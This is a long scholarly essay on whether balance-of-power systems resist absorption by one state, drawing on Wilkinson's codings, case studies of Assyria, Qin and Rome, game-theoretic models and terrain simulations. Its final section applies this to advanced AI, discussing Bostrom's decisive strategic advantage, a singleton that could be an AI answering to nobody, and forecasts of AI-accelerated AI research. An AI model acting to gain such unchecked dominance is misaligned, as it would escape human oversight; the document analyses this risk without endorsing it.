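Wilkinson compared this sequence with the classical European idea that one state pulls ahead and an alliance of the others then restores the balance. Assyria did pull ahead and then decline, but an alliance did not cause the decline. Assyria was the only great power in 830, and by 820 it was no longer on his list of great powers. In between, a dynastic revolt broke out inside Assyria and its western subjects stopped obeying it. The coalition that fought at Qarqar had dissolved more than a decade earlier.

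Wilkinson has also coded India from 550 BCE to 1800 CE, Mesopotamia from about 2700 to 1500 BCE, and Egypt from about 2625 to 1500 BCE. Chase-Dunn, Inoue and Welch (2017), in *Comparing World-Systems*, reuse all five series to study the growth of cities and empires. They report that India moved across the whole scale, from no great power to universal empire. Power in India was most concentrated under the Maurya dynasty in the third century BCE. In Mesopotamia, power became more concentrated under the Akkadian Empire, while Egypt at one point had no great power.

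From the East Asian and Indian series, Wilkinson concludes that no single configuration is normal, whether multipolarity, hegemony or universal empire. He describes long periods in which one pattern or another was fairly stable. His findings count against Waltz, and also against Gilpin if Gilpin's view of empire means that systems naturally move towards unity and stay there.

### Did balance last longer than dominance?

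A defender of balance-of-power theory could accept that dominance was common and still expect it to be fragile, because other states would keep trying to end it. Kaufman and colleagues test a version of the theory that includes this prediction. Wilkinson's East Asian list offers a simple way to check it.

When one power dominated, its dominance had ended 25 years later in 13 of 56 cases. When two or more great powers balanced each other, one power dominated 25 years later in 13 of 57 cases. Both rates are 23 per cent, so dominance was no more fragile than balance.

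Waltz predicted that a disrupted balance would return. East Asia had fourteen periods of dominance by one power, and thirteen of them ended, eleven in a balance and two in a scatter of small states. The fourteenth was still going on in 1850, when the series stops. All thirteen periods of balance also ended, each in dominance by one power, so the series that appears to support Waltz would also support a law that dominance, once lost, is always restored.

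The number of great powers mattered more. When there were more than three, one power came to dominate the system by the next date in only 3 of 32 cases, compared with 10 of 25 when there were two or three. Timing probably explains some of the gap, since a state on its way to dominance removes its rivals and leaves only two or three great powers shortly before it wins. But the gap is large, and it makes sense because a conqueror with only one or two serious rivals has fewer to defeat or buy off.

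The list can also be used to test the political scientist William Fox's 1944 suggestion that systems of three great powers are unstable and tend to become systems of two. East Asia had six periods with three great powers, and none turned directly into a system of two. Four ended with one dominant power and two with more than three great powers. Six periods are too few to settle the question, but they don't support the expectation that the weaker two of three powers will hold the strongest in check.

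### Eight case studies

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years and seven regions, with two studies on Rome. The book that Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth edited gives the studies in full.

| Region and period | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Near East, 900–600 BCE** | Assyria dominated and then fell |
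| **Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE** | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| **India, c. 600–232 BCE** | The kingdom of Magadha came to govern most of the subcontinent |
| **China, to 221 BCE** | Qin absorbed its rivals |
| **Mediterranean, from c. 200 BCE** | Rome dominated the other great powers and later absorbed them |
| **The Americas, 1400–1800 CE** | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both |
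| **East Asia, 1300–1900 CE** | China was usually the leading power, while Korea and Japan kept their own governments |

The eight studies tested the hypothesis that balance is "the normal, ubiquitous state of all international systems". Hegemony was the outcome so often that outcomes alone would have refuted the hypothesis. The editors therefore also asked whether states had tried to balance but been overwhelmed by something else. States often did try, as in the Near Eastern, Chinese and Roman cases, but too late, too briefly or against the wrong rival.

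The book's concluding chapter adds a table, drawn from a larger database, of how many decades systems spent in each polarity. Its editors reject the claim that state systems tend towards balance. Counting in decades is sensible, but it gives a system with 2,000 years of records ten times the weight of one with 200, so a few long histories can determine the result.

Wilkinson and the Wohlforth group agree that balance is not the rule, but the group's case studies make hegemony look like the usual outcome, while Wilkinson finds no usual outcome. They differ mostly because of what they examined. Wilkinson includes centuries in which nobody came close to ruling the system, whereas scholars tend to pick a case for close study because a possible conqueror appeared. In China, for example, Wilkinson's series counts in full more than four centuries of balance before 300 BCE, while the case study is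 meant to explain why Qin won. The case studies are therefore better evidence of what happens once a serious bid to rule the system is under way, and Wilkinson's codings of how often such bids are under way.

### How the answer changes with the question

Someone who asks how often balancing fails could mean several things, and the published codings give a different answer to each.

One power dominated East Asia on 49 per cent of the dates examined. In the Near East between 900 and 720 BCE, one power dominated on 42 per cent of them. These are the right figures for testing whether systems normally have at least two great powers.

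As Levy formulates it, the theory is only that hegemonies do not form, and a lone great power that others ignore is not a hegemon. If unipolarity is left out, one power controlled or governed the rest at 20 per cent of the East Asian dates and at none of the Near Eastern ones. Universal empire, the narrowest measure of failure, existed at 10 per cent of the East Asian dates, so complete failure was unusual at any given time.

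Universal empire was much more common when counted over the whole life of a system. At least three of the five systems Wilkinson has coded became a universal empire at some point: East Asia, India, and the Near Eastern system after it had grown to include the Mediterranean, where he counts Rome. Egypt is probably a fourth, since the whole Egyptian Nile valley stayed united under the pharaohs for centuries at a time. In three of the seven regions in the case studies (India, China and the Mediterranean), one member of the system absorbed most of the others. The count rises to four if the Near Eastern case is extended to Persia's conquests, and to five if Spain's conquest of the Americas is included, although Spain came from outside the system.

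The low and high figures are compatible because a small risk adds up over time. Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance in every 25 years of falling under a single state. The chance is about one in five over 300 years and more than one in two over 1,000 years. Early modern Europe avoided a universal empire for 320 years, but a system with that small risk would do so more often than not, even if its members were not especially good at balancing.

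A government planning for the next ten years should care most about the risk of absorption per decade, which has usually been low, and about whether one power is already making a serious bid for dominance, because the risk is then much higher. The share of systems that were ever absorbed matters more for the very long run.

### The dispute of 2009

The 2007 article led to an exchange in the *European Journal of International Relations*, where it had appeared. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni commented on the group's findings in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), and the group replied.

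The evidence counts heavily against the claim that balance is the normal condition of state systems everywhere. It barely weakens Levy and Thompson's narrower version of the theory, but that version offers little guidance about a new kind of system.

Nexon reached a similar verdict the same year after reviewing four recent books on balancing. He thought that together they gave strong reasons to reject the idea that a balance of power is the "normal condition" or "natural tendency" of world politics. He also noted that realists increasingly disagreed about what balancing is. He advised scholars to study balancing for its own sake instead of treating each finding as a point for or against realism. He added on Duck of Minerva that theorists of other schools had hardly begun to study it this way, even though some accounts of balancing do not depend on realism.

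This advice seems sound. A theory that had to be true always and everywhere was easy to refute, and refuting it leaves open the more useful question of when balancing works.

### Where a system begins and ends

The figures above are less exact than they look, because they depend heavily on where Wilkinson draws the edge of a system. He counts East Asia as a universal empire at only 2 of his 20 dates from 1375 to 1850, because Burma, Thailand and others remained outside Chinese control. But at 18 of the 20 dates, one government, first the Ming dynasty and then the Manchu Qing, ruled nearly all of China proper. If China alone were treated as the system, these centuries would count as an almost unbroken universal empire.

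Neither boundary is wrong. The Ming court had to take the Mongols into account, and in 1449 a Mongol army captured the emperor. But Burma had little effect on the court's decisions in most years. If a system includes every state that occasionally mattered to another, universal empires will be rare almost by definition.

The choice of dates also affects the results. Qin's empire, the clearest case of absorption in East Asian history, does not appear in the series because it rose and fell between 225 and 200 BCE, two of the dates used. In the Near East, someone who looked only at 900 and 800 BCE would find no dominant power and miss the half-century in between when Assyria was dominant.

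The largest gap is in the later history of the Near Eastern system, which Wilkinson calls the Central system because it kept growing until it took in the whole world. According to Chase-Dunn and colleagues, as of 2017 he had not finished coding the period after 700 BCE. The full seven-value series therefore leaves out Assyria at its height, Persia, Rome and all of modern Europe.

The codings also rest on one scholar's judgement of who was powerful. Chase-Dunn and colleagues partly checked them against the land area of the largest state in each system. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures always moved together, and 0 that they were unrelated. After allowing for long-term trends, the correlation was 0.47 in East Asia, 0.40 in Egypt, 0.34 in the Near East, 0.19 in India and 0.16 in Mesopotamia. Only the East Asian figure was statistically significant. Land area is a crude measure,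 since it ignores the size of the rivals and counts desert as much as farmland, but a stronger match would still have given more confidence in the codings.

### Few independent cases

The 116 dates in the East Asian series are not independent, because one unification makes the next more likely. The Han dynasty accounts for many of the early dates when one power dominated, and it inherited its institutions from Qin. Later dynasties learned from the Han, much as Babylon and Persia learned from Assyria.

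Counting only the first time each system was united would be safer, but it leaves perhaps half a dozen cases. Suppose four of seven systems were absorbed. If the true risk were 30 per cent, a result at least that high would still occur by chance about one time in eight, so seven cases are too few to distinguish a moderate risk from a high one.

Empires also attract more study than places where no empire formed, because they leave archives and monuments for historians to work with. Ireland had many competing kingdoms before the Anglo-Norman invasion of the twelfth century, and none of them ever governed the whole island. The Swahili trading cities of East Africa stayed separate until the Portuguese arrived. Both are on Wilkinson's list of eighteen systems, but neither is among the five he has coded. If scholars examined more such places, the share of systems absorbed by one of their own members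 would probably fall.

### Magadha and Sengoku Japan

Ancient India also shows how much the count depends on what one accepts as a state system. Around 600 BCE, northern India had about sixteen large states, some monarchies and others governed by assemblies of nobles. Magadha, on the lower Ganges, conquered its neighbours one after another, including a confederacy of republics known as the Vajji. Under the Maurya dynasty, which took power around 321 BCE, it ruled from Afghanistan to southern India.

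The states of northern India clearly fought and made alliances with one another, so they fit the definition of a system. But much of the evidence comes from Buddhist and Jain texts written down centuries later, and scholars disagree by decades about the dates of the early kings. It is also uncertain how much the Mauryas governed. Many historians think they held the cities and main roads firmly but barely controlled the forests in between. India belongs in the count as a case of absorption, but the evidence reveals little about why the other states failed to balance.

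Japan has the opposite problem, since the events are well documented but it is doubtful whether the units count as separate states. During the Sengoku or "warring states" period, which began in 1467, warlords raised taxes, issued laws and fought wars as if they were independent rulers. No one dominated for about a century. Between 1568 and 1590, Oda Nobunaga and his successor Toyotomi Hideyoshi brought the whole country under one authority.

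Japan's warlords qualify as a state system under Kaufman and colleagues' rule, which counts any group that acts on its own in dealings with others, especially if it has an army. One could also call the period a long civil war, since the warlords all recognised the same emperor and, until 1573, a shogun who was in theory their military commander. But the lords of early China under the Zhou kings qualify by the same rule, and it would be inconsistent to accept China and reject Japan.

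Hideyoshi's victory in 1590 was closer to hegemony than to absorption. Several great lords kept their lands and armies after they submitted to him, and more than 250 domains still had their own lords and administrations in the nineteenth century, until the central government abolished the domains in 1871. Japan therefore counts as a failure of balancing in 1590, but as a universal empire only much later, if at all.

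### How universal empires ended

In Wilkinson's series, East Asia became a universal empire eight separate times. None of these periods covers more than three dates in a row, and all of them ended before the series did. Chase-Dunn and colleagues find the same rise and fall in all five systems, with 59 upturns and 58 downturns in the size of the largest state. By their figures, the Mauryan Empire was larger than any later Indian state, including the Mughal Empire.

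However, an empire could lose its dominance over the system without collapsing. Of the eight times a universal empire ended in East Asia, five left a single great power and three left two or more. The dynasty at the centre usually survived. By Wilkinson's rules, the Qing held a universal empire in 1700. In 1725 they did not, because they were fighting the Oirat Mongols to a stalemate in Central Asia, but nothing had changed for people living in the Chinese provinces.

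The empires that did break up lasted for very different lengths of time. Qin's lasted about fifteen years. The Mauryan empire ended around 185 BCE, less than fifty years after the death of Ashoka, its most powerful king. Persia kept most of its conquests for about two centuries, and Rome held its western provinces for more than four.

When an empire lost control of conquered territory, new states usually replaced it there instead of the old ones. Egypt did regain its independence from Persia, and Qin's rivals came back for a few years, but both had been absorbed recently enough that people remembered them as independent kingdoms. Carthage had been gone for six centuries when Roman rule collapsed in the west, and the Vandals, a people from beyond the Roman frontier, established the new kingdom in North Africa.

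## What separated absorbed systems from surviving ones

Persia, Qin and Rome absorbed the rival kingdoms around them, while no state did so in early modern Europe or in the world after 1991. The table compares the five systems on conditions that might explain the difference: how much conquered land strengthened the conqueror (cumulation), how fast its rivals copied it (emulation), whether those rivals recognised the threat in time, whether they fought each other, and whether outside powers became involved.

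| | Cumulation | Emulation | Threat recognised in time | Rivalry among the weaker states | Outside powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near East: absorbed** | High where governors ruled, low for Assyria in Babylonia and Egypt | Slow; Urartu copied Assyria but was too small | Sometimes | Frequent | Persia rose from the edge of the system |
| **China: absorbed** | High | Partial; no rival matched Qin's whole programme | Not before about 284 BCE | Frequent | None strong enough to matter |
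| **Mediterranean: absorbed** | High in Italy, lower overseas | Slow | No; most Greeks feared nearer kings | Frequent | Rome was the outside power |
| **Europe, 1495–1815: survived** | Low for the Habsburgs, higher for Napoleon | Fast against Napoleon | Usually | Frequent | Britain and Russia did most to stop Napoleon |
| **World after 1991: survived** | Hardly tested, since the United States annexed no rival | Slow, mainly by China | Few states expected conquest | Present, chiefly in Asia | None, because the system covers the world |

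In all three absorptions, the conqueror could readily turn conquered territory into more power (high cumulation), while the weaker states copied its methods slowly or only in part and quarrelled among themselves. Persia gained a great deal from its conquests because it took over provinces that earlier empires had organised, along with the Phoenician fleet. The quarrels help explain how a conqueror could win, but not why would-be conquerors failed in Europe, where quarrels were just as common. France and the Habsburgs fought for two centuries, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland.

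In some absorbed systems, rulers recognized the threat early. Damascus and Hamath resisted Assyria within a few years after it reached the Mediterranean, but their coalition fell apart. Croesus, if Herodotus is right, sought allies soon after Cyrus had beaten the Medes, but they gathered too slowly. In China and Greece, however, rulers misjudged which state would prove most dangerous.

Newcomers did not reliably restore the balance. The Medes helped destroy Assyria, but Persia rose from within the Median sphere and conquered its neighbors. Rome entered the Greek world as a protector against Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III, and later absorbed it.

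Kaufman and colleagues found no effect of geography that held across their cases. Mountains may have kept Greece divided, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran. City-states on the Mesopotamian plain arguably resisted empires as well as the Greek ones did. The Aegean was a barrier to Persia, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route.

### How cumulation changes the coalition that is needed

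Suppose a system has seven states, as China had in 356 BCE. The leader has a strength of 16, each of its six rivals has 14, and the stronger side always wins. The table shows how many rivals must combine to outweigh the leader as it conquers them one by one, first if it gains all of each conquered state's strength and then if it gains only a quarter of it.

| Conquests so far | Rivals left | Leader's strength if it gains all | Rivals needed | Leader's strength if it gains a quarter | Rivals needed |
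|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| **1** | 5 | 30 | 3 | 19.5 | 2 |
| **2** | 4 | 44 | 4 | 23 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 58 | None suffices | 26.5 | 2 |
| **4** | 2 | 72 | None suffices | 30 | None suffices |

With full cumulation, the leader adds all the strength of each state it conquers to its own. The smallest coalition that can defeat it grows from two of its six rivals at the start to three of five after the first conquest and all four after the second. After the third conquest, the leader has a strength of 58 and its three remaining rivals have 42 combined, so no coalition can win. If the leader gains only a quarter of each conquered state's strength, any two rivals can defeat it until the fourth conquest.

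Cumulation thus has its largest effect on how many rulers must agree. At the start, any of the fifteen pairs of rivals could stop the leader. After two conquests with full cumulation, only a coalition of all four remaining rivals can win, so it fails if a single ruler takes a bribe or stays neutral. With a cumulation of one quarter, any of the six remaining pairs could still stop the leader. Qin's practice of buying off one state at a time was therefore much more effective late in its rise than it would have been early on.

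Low cumulation does not prevent absorption, because each conquest removes a possible member of the coalition. Even if conquest added nothing to the leader's strength, the leader would still have 16 after five conquests and would face one last rival with 14. Low cumulation does give the rivals more time and lets more of them stay out of the coalition.

Hui describes this process with a distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Negative feedback pushes a system back towards where it was, as when a conquest provokes a coalition. Positive feedback pushes it further in the same direction, as when a conquest provides resources for the next one. Waltz's theory relies on negative feedback. The example has both, since each conquest gives the survivors more reason to combine but makes it harder for them to win.

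When a state joins the leader, the immediate effect is the same as if the leader had conquered it and gained all its strength. If one of the five survivors sides with a leader of strength 30, the two have a combined strength of 44, and the other four must all unite to balance them. But allies can leave, as Napoleon's did in 1813, much more easily than conquered provinces can.

The example leaves out many things that matter in real wars:

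- The weaker side sometimes wins, and armies lose strength in battle and over distance.
- Conquered people may revolt, so a new province can cost more than it yields for years, as Babylonia did for Assyria.
- Allies rarely fight as one army. If a coalition is worth only three quarters of its members' combined strength, then with full cumulation no coalition suffices after the second conquest.
- Rivals attack each other, and they can also reform.

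Suppose that each survivor gains 3 points after every conquest by copying the leader. With full cumulation, the last three rivals would together have 69 points after the third conquest, enough to outweigh the leader's 67. But the leader would also be 9 points stronger than if nobody had reformed, because it would have absorbed the gains that conquered states made before they fell. Qin similarly found its rivals' lands easier to govern because those rivals had built administrations of their own.

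### Games in which every state can survive

Several game theorists have asked whether rulers who calculate correctly would ever let one state absorb the rest. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, an article on simulating such systems over the internet, reports that theorists across this literature call a system stable when every state can guarantee its own survival. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define a stricter condition, resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others.

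*System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) concludes that both kinds of stability are possible. In its basic model, total resources are fixed, everyone knows how much each state has, and any coalition with more than half can take everything from the others. A state is safe if it is "essential", meaning it could turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining.

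In a system of four states with strengths of 40, 30, 25 and 5, any two of the three larger states have more than half of the total, so each of them is essential. The others can safely divide up the smallest state because no coalition needs its 5 to reach a majority. The three larger states hesitate to destroy one another. If the states with 40 and 30 eliminated the one with 25, the state with 30 would have no ally left to help it when its partner attacked.

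A threatened state in this model can also protect itself by giving up land. If the state with 25 points gives 10 to the state with 40, the recipient has exactly half the total. Neither it nor the other states combined can then overpower the other side, so the wars stop. Han and Wei tried something similar when they gave up territory to Qin, but Qin kept advancing. The bargain holds only if all the other states stay united against the one with half, and Qin spent heavily to keep its rivals divided.

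By the same test, all seven states in the example with strengths of 16 and 14 would be safe at the start, since each is essential. The model therefore predicts survival in a system much like the one Qin absorbed. This result depends on rulers foreseeing every later betrayal and refusing gains that would leave them exposed. The king of Chu failed to do this when he gave up his alliance with Qi for a promise of land.

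In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) set aside the formal treatment of coalitions and modelled states that move in turn and have nobody to enforce their agreements. They found at least one imaginary world in which a balance of power protects every state, and compared it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The comparison is apt because alliances in the model hold as long as they serve their members' interests, and nothing else obstructs joint action. Real states can face other obstacles, so the result does not show that balancing will protect them.

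Wagner reached a similar result in a different way in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986). In Wagner's model, systems of two, three, four or five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss. Conflict makes these systems more stable because it gives bystanders a reason to rescue a state under attack. The Seleucid king Antiochus III had that reason to help Macedon when Rome attacked it in 200 BCE, but he did not intervene.

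The models show that self-interest under anarchy need not end in one state's rule, a question nobody could have settled by looking at cases. They are much less informative about how often real states will meet the conditions for survival.

### When strength keeps changing

*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman 2016) models any number of countries that bargain over resources, with war as the alternative. Each country knows how strong the others are, so no war starts by mistake. A country's strength changes over time, partly by chance and partly according to how much it consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable in this model and soon spreads through the whole network of countries.

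Patience makes cooperation harder here, because the heavy losses of a war come once, while the gains from removing a rival last. In many other repeated games it makes cooperation easier, because players value the rewards of staying on good terms. Suppose war brings a one-time loss of 20 and a lasting gain of 2 a year. A ruler who discounts the future by 20 per cent a year values that gain at 10 and keeps the peace, but one who discounts it by 5 per cent values it at 40 and fights. A treaty cannot easily remove the temptation, since a country that becomes stronger later can demand new terms.

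Krainin and Wiseman find that less patient countries can keep the peace more easily if they are equally strong or if something preserves the inequalities between them. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect. Their result concerns war and does not show that one state ends up ruling the rest, but it suggests that a stable hierarchy can be safer than a shifting one. This fits the decades when Rome dominated kingdoms it had not yet annexed, although those kingdoms eventually lost their independence.

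Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* presents a contrasting model with three countries, full information and no change over time. War never happens in it, but the threat of war determines who allies with whom. A strong ally can put more pressure on the third country, but it also demands a larger share of what the alliance gains. Whether a country balances or bandwagons depends on this trade-off. Peace is certain in this model but impossible among patient countries in the other, most likely because strength changes only in the other, though the two models also differ in other ways.

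### Cederman's simulated empires

The game theorists begin with a list of states. Lars-Erik Cederman simulated a grid of many small states in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) to see where the great powers on such a list come from. Some are predators that attack a neighbour when they have a clear local advantage, and the others only defend themselves. The winner turns the loser into a province and draws resources from it, so a few victories can make a predator much larger than its neighbours.

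Cederman's simulated states follow simple rules and do not look far ahead. Chance strongly affects the outcome, with some runs ending in several large powers and others in a single empire. Strong defences and defensive alliances, which theorists usually expect to preserve a balance, could make a single empire more likely. They stop most predators early, so when one does manage to expand, no other power is large enough to oppose it.

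This result fits a pattern in Wilkinson's East Asian data, where systems with more than three great powers seldom fell under one power by the next date in the series. It also makes the breakup of an early conqueror less reassuring, because a system in which every early bid for dominance fails may contain no state able to stop a later one.

In *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), Cederman started with about 200 states on a 50-by-50 grid and let technology improve over time, which let capitals draw more from distant provinces and fight farther away. The simulation produced many small wars and a few enormous ones, in roughly the proportions found in European history. War spread because states near fighting became more likely to look for targets of their own. Absorption in these simulations depends on which states gain a local advantage and how far their power can reach, and it does not require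 any ruler to plan an empire.

### Fractured land

In 1997, Jared Diamond popularized the idea that geography united China and kept Europe divided. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea with a simulation on real terrain. It divides the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs to 1500 CE in five-year steps.

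In each step, a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, more often where the land is productive. On easy ground, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined farm output, so a state with 60 units of output beats one with 40 in 60 per cent of wars. Mountains, heat and cold make a stalemate more likely. On very rugged ground, two thirds of wars end without a conquest, so the stronger state's chance falls to 20 per cent and the weaker one's to about 13. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon. Border hexagons can also break away.

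Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the model 30 times and measured unity with an index that sums the squares of each state's share of a region. The index is 1 when one state holds the whole region and 0.2 when five states hold equal shares. China's average passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, around 500 CE, and approached 1 by step 500, when Western Europe's was about 0.2.

They then removed possible causes to see which ones mattered.

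| What the simulation includes | Result |
|---|---|
| **Obstacles and real differences in farmland** | China unites, Europe stays divided |
| **Obstacles, but equally good farmland everywhere** | Nearly the same |
| **Real differences in farmland, but no obstacles** | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| **Neither** | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

In the model, either the distribution of farmland or the location of mountains and seas is enough to make China unite sooner than Europe. North China has a large, flat and fertile plain close to several others, so a state that wins there soon has more resources than any rival. Europe's best farmland is scattered, and mountains and seas separate several regions of similar size, so several medium-sized states grow up at once.

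The historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than a third of China's traditional farming heartland lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer convincingly that the location of the mountains matters more than their total area. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, away from the northern plain, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate some of Europe's richest regions.

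The Scholar's Stage's *Geography and Chinese History* criticizes such theories for concentrating on China's unified empires. From 221 BCE to 1911, China was united for 1,142 of 2,132 years, a little over half the time. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues added random crises to the model, simulated China alternated between unity and division, and Europe never fully united. They also started some runs from a map of 250 CE, when Rome was intact and China had split into three. In these runs, China always reunited, but the Roman Empire never came back if it collapsed.

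The model cannot easily produce the Roman Empire. Neither better harvests around the Mediterranean nor a military advantage for Rome was enough on its own. With both, larger empires appeared, but they did not regularly extend beyond the Alps. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that Rome's rise owed much to luck. They may be right, but then their theory leaves one of the three absorptions largely unexplained.

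The basic version also fits Africa and the Americas poorly. It produces large states in every part of sub-Saharan Africa, although before 1500 few large states there lasted long. It also produces empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, whereas the most developed American states before Columbus were in Mexico, Central America and the Andes. Adjusting for factors such as tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertiliser in Peru brings the results much closer to history. These adjustments are reasonable, but the researchers made them already knowing what had happened.

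In the basic version of the model, the simulated states that unify China start from the central plain or the plains along the Yangtze. The homeland of Qin, the actual unifier, lies further west and appears among the starting points only when the model includes the steppe and the fertile loess soils.

The simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues has no alliances. They left out strategy because it would have made the model too slow to run, and they expect that adding it would strengthen their results. Several centres in Europe could have supported a coalition, but in China, they argue, the early growth of a large northern state made resistance futile, so the other states sided with it and balancing was probably never workable. This last claim goes too far, because balancing had helped keep several great powers alive in China for more than three centuries, and coalitions beat Qin as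 late as 247 BCE.

The model also assumes high cumulation everywhere. A state can use the full output of the territory it holds on land and a third of the output of territory across the sea. A conqueror in Spain therefore gains as much from a province as a conqueror in China gains from one of equal quality, and mercenaries, sold offices or stubborn assemblies never reduce the yield. Because the simulation gives both regions the same institutions, it shows that terrain could have produced the difference between China and Europe without any help from institutions, but it cannot show that institutions were unimportant.

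### How far five cases can separate the causes

Comparing whole systems cannot show which difference kept Europe from being absorbed, because Europe differed from the absorbed systems in several ways at once. If each of the five conditions in the opening table were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, but there are only five cases here. In one of them, the leading state never tried to conquer the rest.

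The conditions are also related. Good administration lets a conqueror exploit new land and is the hardest thing for rivals to copy, so it may explain both high cumulation and slow emulation. Rulers are more likely to recognize a threat in time if the rival grows slowly.

Comparisons within a single system are more informative, because geography and culture stay much the same. Qin's fortunes changed after its reforms of 356 BCE, although it occupied similar ground before and after them. Assyria gained strength from Syria, which it governed directly, but exhausted itself in Babylonia. Napoleon faced the same mountains and many of the same opponents as Louis XIV, but came much closer to ruling Europe once France had conscription and could draw troops and taxes from its neighbours. These comparisons all suggest that cumulation mattered, though none isolates its effect completely. Qin's reforms,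 for example, also made its own people fight harder, which would have helped even if it had gained nothing from its conquests.

These cases give less support to the idea that early recognition or outside help generally protects a system. Historians who know the result can always find a date by which the losers should have seen it coming. Cumulation carries a similar risk of hindsight, because winners leave better records of what they took. Scholars can check it against other evidence, such as how many soldiers a conquered region supplied and how long it stayed peaceful, but they have not measured this evidence in the same way for every case.

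The most useful new cases would be exceptions to the pattern, either a conqueror that exploited its gains well and still failed or one that exploited them badly and still won. Magadha may have won despite exploiting its gains badly, if its hold on India was as loose as many historians think, but the surviving texts contain too little about its taxes and armies to tell.

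## How advanced AI could let one state overtake all the others

Assyria, Qin and Rome gained much of their strength by conquering other states, and each conquest gave the survivors some warning. Advanced AI might let a state become just as dominant without taking anything from its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to argue in full that this could happen, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking.

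Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". The holder could use it to create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A universal empire that covered the whole world would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world government or an AI that answered to nobody.

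In Bostrom's account, whether the front-runner wins depends on how its lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competitors in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Followers would have time to catch up during a takeoff that lasted decades, but if it lasted days, a project with a lead of a few months would finish its takeoff before any other project began one. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or years.

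### AI that speeds up AI research

A state could pull ahead through AI research if four things happened:

1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of building better AI systems.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next, and the gains continue for a long time before they run out.
3. Foreign rivals reach this stage later and cannot quickly copy the results.
4. The state controls its leading developers well enough to use what they build.

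There is already evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent three months inside the American company Anthropic (Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

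AI probably did not cause all of this acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

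Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading American company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. A Chinese rival stays only months behind, partly by stealing a model, and American officials treat the narrow gap as a reason to keep racing.

The group's forecasts have moved a good deal since then. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November,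 all the forecasters in the latest update expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by that month was below 4 per cent. The new forecasts deserve attention, but they rely heavily on estimates for one company, and the group published them quickly and warned that they might contain errors.

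Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the gains will continue for long. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil describes a feedback loop in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed stock of chips and data, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this in the next three years, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the loop above 50 per cent. If it happens, a rival that starts six months behind could end up behind by what would once have been ten years of progress.

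Even a strong feedback loop would not widen a country's lead if its rivals sped up at the same time. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and works at 1.7 times the old pace while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the lead has grown to about 14 months of progress at the old pace. But if the follower also reaches the faster pace after six months, the lead stops growing at about ten months.

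This process resembles Qin's rise after its reforms, since each gain makes the next one easier. However, when Qin took a district, its rival lost the farmers and soldiers there. A breakthrough in AI research leaves the rival's laboratories intact, and the rival may be able to obtain the same knowledge. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too.

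### What a lag of a few months means

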